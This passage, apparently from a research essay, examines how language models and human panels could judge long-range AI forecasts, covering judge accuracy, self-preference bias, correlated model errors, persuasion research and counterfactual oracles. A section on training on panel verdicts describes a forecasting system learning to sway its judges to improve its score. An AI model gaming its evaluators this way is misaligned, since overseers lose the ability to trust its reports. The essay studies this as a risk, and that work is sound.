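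Models did worse on a less selective set of questions. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models resolve 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi using the same search results. Each model was right 81–82% of the time, and the best way of combining their votes reached 83%. Accuracy was 93% for sports but 58% for questions about companies.

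These models were weaker than Gemini 3 Pro and couldn't run their own searches, so the choice of questions accounts for only part of the gap. Today's models would probably make fewer factual errors on both sets.

### Firm answers to vague questions

When a word has several reasonable meanings, a model will often pick one and answer confidently. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this ambiguity collapse and object that it bypasses the debate through which people usually settle a meaning. One of their examples is a school district in Iowa that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", which state law had prohibited. A "yes" or "no" from the model hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case.

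A human judge who votes "yes" on a vague forecast also picks a meaning, but if nine judges split 5–4, the organisers can see that something is unclear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that a model applies its reading on a huge scale, that users tend to treat its answer as final, and that there is usually no procedure for appeal. Their argument is conceptual, and they didn't measure how often models do this.

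Some of the FutureSearch results fit the argument. The expert would have annulled three questions in 100, which suggests about 45 in the full set of 1,499. The system annulled five, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. The expert's three cases involved missing data rather than vague wording, but the agents still gave firm answers where "can't tell" would have been correct.

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions with disputed resolutions. They asked each model for the right resolution three times and compared its answers with the final verdicts of Polymarket's dispute process. The best model matched 90% of the verdicts. Another model gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the questions, so an organiser who saw only its answers would probably not realise that every question had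 been disputed.

The 90% figure also measures agreement with verdicts, which may be wrong. On the question about Zelensky's suit, a model would score a point for agreeing with the token holders, whether or not they were right.

Models may not help much in finding vague questions in advance either. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had led to disputes. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

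Organisers could look for ambiguity in a forecast's criteria by having a model apply several paraphrases of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this process for content-moderation policies, with cases that get inconsistent verdicts going back to the policy writers. At FutureSearch, two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while the agent with a different prompt disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. It would also make sense to ask the model for every defensible reading and a verdict under each, in case all the paraphrases lead it to the same reading.

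### Judges that favour their relatives

Language models often rate their own answers too highly, a tendency called self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this in yes-or-no grading, using criteria that a computer program can check, such as "no commas". They counted how often each judge passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to make this mistake with their own answers than with those of unrelated models.

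Models' bias in judging their own answers varies a lot. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, although it was the most accurate judge, at 97%. On medical answers, one of Meta's Llama models graded its own answers more harshly than others'. *UDA* (2025) reports that the scores models gave their own answers on one benchmark ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high.

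A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by comparing the judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used another method in *Who Judges Matters*. They had four families of models judge one another's answers in pairs, with no model judging its own. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 16 percentage points more than other answers, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi answers. But the Qwen answers were the strongest and the Yi answers the weakest. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four judges favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

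Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges found their relatives' text easier to predict, and the family effect shrank by 61% when the analysis took predictability into account. (Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove predictability is the cause.)

None of these studies tested forecasts. Organisers can avoid much of the self-preference problem by keeping forecasts sealed until the verdict, since a judge doesn't need to see a forecast to decide whether something happened. A bare "70%" also has no style to recognise. With sealed forecasts, self-preference should matter mainly when a model grades a forecaster's reasoning or interprets a vaguely worded forecast. A judge from an unrelated model family would be better for those tasks. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

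### How much agreement is worth

Sealing the forecasts doesn't prevent shared mistakes. A forecaster and a judge trained on similar text may interpret "rapid" the same way even if neither has seen the other's answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Kota's results show how much shared errors can weaken the evidence from agreement between models. DeepSeek's model, one of the three, was right on 82% of the questions. If the errors of Meta's Llama model had been independent of DeepSeek's, the answers they agreed on would have been right 95% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, so their shared answers were right only 85% of the time. The models come from different companies, though reading the same search results probably made their errors more alike.

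Adding more models to a panel may not help much. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were together worth only about two independent votes, while the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Adding a few people to a panel of models may therefore help more than adding several more models, as long as the people haven't taken their views from the models.

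The FutureSearch test shows how this could affect a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions, and it was also the best of the forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. The expert found wrong yes-or-no answers on two questions in 100. Suppose that on those 2%, Gemini had given the wrong answer a 90% chance and GPT-5 had given it 50%. The errors would then improve Gemini's average score by

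0.02 × (0.81 − 0.01) = 0.016

and leave GPT-5's unchanged, which is enough to account for the whole lead. This is an extreme case, and Gemini probably was the better forecaster. But the expert's sample is too small to rule out some effect of this kind.

A model judging in 2045 will have learned from almost twenty more years of text than a forecaster from 2026, so the two should share fewer mistakes. They may still not be independent. Pombal and colleagues think most models are probably related to some degree, because they learn from similar data or from one another's output.

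### Dividing the work between models and people

Kota proposes using three language models to settle the easy questions. If all three give the same answer with high confidence, the organisers accept it. Otherwise, people decide. On the Kalshi questions, this rule would have accepted 47% of the answers, of which 97.87% were right. Since the models were right on 83% of all the questions, they must have been right on only about 70% of the rest.

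This was a simulation, so nobody tested how well people would do on the remaining questions. Kota also derived the rule from the same questions used to measure its accuracy, which may overstate that accuracy.

The models in such a system should vote separately. When Kota showed each model the others' reasoning and let it revise its answer, accuracy fell to 76%, because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that other models had given confidently.

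For broad verdicts, the accepted answers are the bigger worry because no person checks them. Three models could all give the confident answer that hospitals "routinely" use AI because they apply the same definition of the word. Organisers should have people check a random sample of the unanimous answers too. A sample of 100 would contain about two mistakes at Kota's error rate.

A more cautious design would leave the verdict entirely to human judges. The models would collect dated documents, list the possible readings of the forecast, and find evidence for and against each one. But the judges would depend on what the models found, and Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking the source. The judges would therefore need the original documents, and a model from another developer could search for evidence that the first model missed. None of the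 tests described here measured whether people reach better verdicts with this kind of help.

Organisers with thousands of forecasts could also have a model grade all of them and a human panel grade a random few hundred. Comparing the two would give the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate against the panel. The sample would be as hard as the rest of the forecasts, unlike control questions with known answers. The comparison would also help to reveal mistakes that the model shares with an AI forecaster. If an AI forecaster scores much better under the model's verdicts than under the panel's on the same questions, while unrelated forecasters don't, the model is probably repeating that forecaster's errors.

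## Judges whose views were shaped by the forecasts

A forecaster and a judge may share mistakes because they learned from the same sources, or because the judge learned from the forecaster. If an AI system predicts in 2026 that progress will be rapid, and officials, journalists and investors repeat the prediction for nearly two decades, some judges in 2045 may vote "rapid" partly because they have heard it so often.

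A forecast can affect its own score in three ways:

- It changes what the judges believe.
- It changes what happens, for instance by attracting investment that speeds up AI research.
- A developer trains the system on panel verdicts, and the system learns what judges tend to say, or how to sway them.

These problems need different remedies. The panel can still reach a correct verdict on events that a forecast changed, but if the forecast changed the judges' beliefs, the forecaster can get a good score for something that never happened.

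### When the verdict moves towards the forecast

Suppose an AI system forecasts in 2026 that AI will write 70% of new commercial software in 2045. Nobody measures this in 2045, so the organisers ask the panel to estimate the current share. The judges have been reading about the forecast for years and say 50%, whereas judges who had never heard of it would say 30%.

Let f be the forecast, v the judges' independent view, and k the fraction of the distance from v to f that the forecast moves them. The verdict is v + k(f − v), so the measured error is

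f − [v + k(f − v)] = (1 − k)(f − v).

The squared error is therefore (1 − k)² times what it would have been with independent judges. Here f − v = 0.4 and k = 0.5, so the system scores 0.04 instead of 0.16.

A famous forecast's influence on the judges can worsen other forecasters' scores. Suppose a rival forecast 30% in 2026 and nobody read it. That forecast matches the judges' independent view exactly, but it now misses their verdict by k(f − v) and also scores 0.04. Whenever k is above one half, the famous forecast beats the unread one, however far the famous forecast was from the judges' independent view.

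The organisers can't tell from the verdict whether the forecasts influenced the judges. A 20-point gap between forecast and verdict could come from independent judges, or from judges who would have been 40 points away if they hadn't read the forecast.

### How far people follow advice

Psychologists measure k in experiments and call it the weight of advice. They ask someone for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and let them revise. The weight is

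(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) found a lower weight in an eight-month forecasting tournament. Some participants saw forecasts from statistical models and gave them an average weight of 14%, while others saw only historical data. But those models often did no better than people, and judges may give more weight to AI systems that now match superforecasters on short-range questions.

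Several AI advisers can also have more influence than one. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people forecast the outcomes of municipal tasks. When they saw advice from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight. If both sources gave the same number, k would be about two thirds.

The table applies these weights to the software example, where independent judges would give a squared error of 0.16.

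| Source of advice | k | Measured squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical models in the tournament | 14% | 0.118 |
| Adviser who seems poor | 32% | 0.074 |
| Adviser with a neutral description | 37% | 0.064 |
| Adviser who seems good | 48% | 0.043 |
| Two AI sources that agree | about 67% | 0.018 |

A single k is a simplification because, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out, an average weight can hide a mixture of strategies. If half the judges ignore the forecast and half copy it, the panel's average moves halfway to the forecast. But if the organisers score the forecast against each judge separately and average the results, the system gets 0.08 instead of 0.04.

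The weight people give to advice can also depend on what they already believe. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. People changed their judgments most when the AI contradicted a confident opinion and hardly at all when it confirmed one. If judges behave the same way, a forecast will influence them most where it was furthest from their own view, which is also where it would score worst against an independent verdict.

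Experts, too, seem to be influenced by other people's judgments. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues had medical faculty rate research proposals and then showed them made-up scores from anonymous "other reviewers". According to *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), 47% of the faculty changed their scores, and all but one of the changes were towards the scores they had seen.

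### What persuasion experiments found

A forecast can also come with arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters who had chosen and researched the issues. When the researchers limited an AI to human-length messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

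The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. This suggests organisers should worry more about a long AI-written case for a forecast than about a forecast given only as a number.

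When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. With some participants, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval that included zero, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

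One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic. AI researchers probably discuss the future of AI with chatbots much more often than that. But the participants whose conversations gave it the most chances were no more persuaded than the others, so frequency alone doesn't explain the small effect. The timing of the measurements also differed. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and the results from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that most of it would have faded within a year.

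Either effect could change the result of a close vote. If each of nine judges independently has a 45% chance of voting "yes", the chance of a "yes" majority is 38%. Raising each judge's chance by one percentage point increases this to 40%, while raising it by 21 points increases it to about 84%. An AI assistant that argues for one answer while helping judges review the evidence could therefore bias the verdict more than years of passing remarks.

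### Influence on experts over years

None of these experiments measures how far an AI's forecasts move expert opinion over ten or twenty years, which is what the organisers most need to know. Participants in the persuasion experiments were members of the public talking about policy. Experts may be better at resisting arguments in their own field, but they are also more likely to read the forecasts, cite them and build careers on them.

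Central banks are a rough comparison, because they publish inflation forecasts that professional forecasters track for years. *Do Central Bank forecasts influence private agents?* found that these forecasts influenced professional forecasters in Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, and found no link between the influence and the forecasts' accuracy. One explanation, described in OFCE's *Can the central banks influence the expectations of private agents*, is that the forecasts reveal something about the bank's future decisions. An AI company's forecast could likewise reveal its plans, in which case being influenced by it would be partly reasonable.

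Publishing more doesn't always have an effect. In a study of 23 countries, *How Do Central Bank Projections and Forward Guidance Influence Private-Sector Forecasts?*, Jain and Sutherland found that private forecasts became neither more accurate nor more alike when central banks published projections of their own interest rates. Inflation forecasters also learn the true figure soon afterwards, which limits how long they can follow a bad forecast, whereas judges deciding whether progress was "rapid" have no such figure to check against.

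### Learning from a good forecast

Judges who agree with a forecast because they read it are not always a problem, since a good forecast should teach people something. Suppose AI writes 70% of new software in 2045, as the system predicted, but judges who hadn't read the forecast would say 30% because they don't know how companies work by then. If reading the forecast moves their verdict to 50%, the verdict becomes more accurate. The system's squared error also falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which is closer to the zero it deserves.

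If the true figure is 30%, the same movement makes both the verdict and the score worse. The organisers see the same numbers in both cases, so they can't tell from the movement alone whether the judges learned something or anchored on a familiar number. Even when the judges were right to follow the forecast, their agreement isn't independent evidence that it was correct.

A forecast can change a judge's view by pointing her to evidence or by making its estimate familiar. One judge might check the company records a forecast cites and conclude that 70% is about right, which she could have done from the records alone. Another might think 70% sounds about right because she has heard it for years.

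Organisers could look for this difference with control questions, giving some judges an accurate forecast and others an inaccurate one. Judges who are learning from the forecasts should follow the accurate one much more closely. Abeliuk and colleagues found a pattern like this among skilled forecasters, who gave machine forecasts more weight when they were outperforming other people's. Less skilled forecasters showed little sign of it.

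People can also benefit from flawed advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One version gave careful advice, and the researchers designed another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate than those of a control group that used a weaker model, which gave no numerical forecasts. So a judge who moves towards an imperfect forecast isn't necessarily making a mistake.

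To test for anchoring another way, a panel's organisers could show some judges a forecast, reveal that it came from a faulty calculation, and then give all the judges the same evidence. If the judges who had seen the faulty number still ended up closer to it than the others, that would be anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trial, in which some reviewers scored a flawed paper and revised their scores after seeing a corrected version, while others saw only the corrected version. Without anchoring, the two groups' final scores should look the same. The drawback of this test is that the organisers have to mislead some of their judges, who may trust them less afterwards.

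When the outcomes are known, organisers can also separate the two effects statistically. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the change in the crowd's forecast with the gap between the crowd's earlier forecast and the eventual outcome, and with the gap between that earlier forecast and the language models' predictions. Crowd forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but movement towards the eventual outcomes could explain this. After accounting for that movement, the remaining shift towards the models was small and not statistically significant.

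This is only weak evidence that the models had no influence. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Spiro calculates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. The method also requires known answers, so a panel could use it on control questions but not on whether there had been "rapid progress".

### Forecasts that change what happens

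A forecast can also change the event itself, which researchers call performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes the standard reply, that a forecaster can look for a number that equals the outcome it will cause. Such a number exists in principle if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

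A simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, shows how this works. (Stuart Armstrong also organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions.) A company would earn a profit of 6 if nobody published a forecast. If someone does, its profit becomes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A forecast of 6 produces a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so it is wrong. The forecast that comes true is the solution of

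f = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6f,

which is 10.5.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible, regardless of how the forecasts influence them, but that they are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that AI will replace radiologists by 2040 could discourage students from entering the field, and hospitals might then buy AI because they can't find radiologists. A panel would correctly say that the forecast came true, and the forecaster would get a good score for an outcome that the forecast helped to cause.

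A forecast can also make itself false by serving as a warning. If a system gives an 80% chance of a major AI-enabled attack on the power grid, and the government responds by improving security and prevents the attack, the system's Brier score is 0.64. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people should want forecasts of risks to make themselves false. More accurate judges wouldn't help, because the verdict that no attack happened is already correct. Organisers could ask for the probability of an attack if the government doesn't act, but they could score the answer only if the government did nothing.

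### Training a system on verdicts

A developer can't wait until 2045 to train a system, but it could train one on the verdicts of panels that meet every year. As with any score based on verdicts, this would reward the system for predicting what the judges will decide, including their mistakes. If the judges also read its forecasts, the system could improve its score by influencing their views.

In the model above, the squared error is (1 − k)²(f − v)². Persuading the judges to move halfway to the forecast reduces it as much as halving the distance between the forecast and their independent view. Training rewards both equally unless the developer can tell them apart. If more persuasive explanations lead to better scores, training will favour them even if the system doesn't plan to persuade anyone. This is a concern because the findings on persuasion suggest that false claims persuade people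 about as well as true ones.

No study described here trained a forecaster on a panel's verdicts, so this risk remains theoretical. Velez and colleagues note that their chatbot received only written instructions to persuade, and that further training can make models more persuasive. A developer could reduce the risk by showing judges only the system's probability, or none of its output.

### Recording and tracking the judges' beliefs

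Organisers can record the judges' views at the start and ask the same questions again at intervals. LEAP has done this once with its question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Panelists give a probability for each of the ten levels on a scale from the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity level 8 and agriculture level 9.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both its first survey, in summer 2025, and its eighth, in April and May 2026. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

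This shows that a panel can track opinion on a question with no measurable answer, but not why people changed their minds. AI improved a great deal in those nine months, and panelists may also have read one another's published forecasts. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) describes the same difficulty with reviewers whose scores converged after they saw each other's reviews. Without a comparison group that hadn't seen the reviews, the researchers couldn't attribute the convergence to influence alone.

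Surveying people just before and after a known event would make it clearer what changed their views. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial on whether language models help novices with laboratory work, then surveyed them again after revealing the results. Organisers could likewise survey experts just before and after a prominent AI forecast is published.

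Tracking takes the judges' time every year and, like any record of early views, leaves out judges recruited later. The 2026 answers also don't give the model's v, which is what the judges would believe in 2045 if they had lived through the same events without the forecast.

### Keeping some judges away from the forecasts

A randomised experiment can estimate v more directly. The organisers assign half the judges to read the forecasts and ask the other half to avoid them. If the readers say 50%, the others say 30% and the forecast was 70%, then

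k = (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.5.

The organisers can then score the forecasts using only the unexposed group's verdict. This makes the panel smaller, and some judges will read the forecasts anyway. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable experiment at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them for limited purposes. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used one, compared with 91.5% of the others.

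If judges read forecasts at those rates, the two groups would differ in exposure by only 69 percentage points, so the 20-point difference in the example would shrink to about 14 points. Organisers could correct for this by asking the judges what they had read, if they answered honestly.

The experiment would also need many judges. Suppose 70 LEAP panelists remained and were split into two groups of 35. With a standard deviation of 20 points between judges, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 5 points, so an influence of 20 points would be clear but one of 5 points would not.

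A judge can easily avoid a forecast for a few weeks before a vote, but it is nearly impossible for someone who works on AI to avoid it for twenty years. Even a judge who never reads it will have colleagues who did. An experiment that starts in 2045 therefore measures the effect of rereading the forecast and misses most of the influence it has already had.

### Sealing forecasts

The surest way to keep a forecast from influencing judges is to record it with a date stamp and hide it until they have voted. A sealed forecast also can't change events, and a system can't use it to persuade anyone. The main drawback is that the forecast helps no one in the meantime. Governments want forecasts about 2045 so that they can prepare for it, which they can't do if the forecasts stay sealed until then.

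Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a compromise, which they call a counterfactual oracle. People read most of the system's answers, and those answers never affect its reward. Occasionally, a random "erasure event" hides an answer, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. If S is a proper scoring rule that the system tries to maximise, F is the outcome and I is 1 when an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, the reward is

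I × S(F, answer).

The system can gain only when nobody reads its answer, so manipulating readers doesn't benefit it. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if the answer stays hidden. For the company in the simulation, that prediction is 6. When the answer was hidden, the trained system's error fell to zero. When people could read it, profits rose to 7.8 and the answer was wrong. Published answers of this kind predict what would happen if nobody read them, which is useful for a warning but less useful for a company planning its budget.

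For a long-range panel, the organisers could collect 1,000 forecasts, seal a random 5%, and score only those. They should choose which to seal after the system has answered, so that it can't treat sealed questions differently. If the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, scoring 50 forecasts instead of 1,000 raises the standard error of the average from 0.006 to 0.028, which is larger than many differences between forecasters.

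The hidden forecasts would also have to be hard to infer from the published ones. If the system publishes forecasts of rapid progress in programming, medicine and robotics, readers can guess the sealed forecast about science. Sealing whole topics would be safer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that after an erasure, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question, because its answer could influence events in place of the hidden one. This matters more if other systems would give a similar answer, and Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. The rule seems impossible to enforce for public AI systems, since anyone who wants the missing forecast can ask another model.
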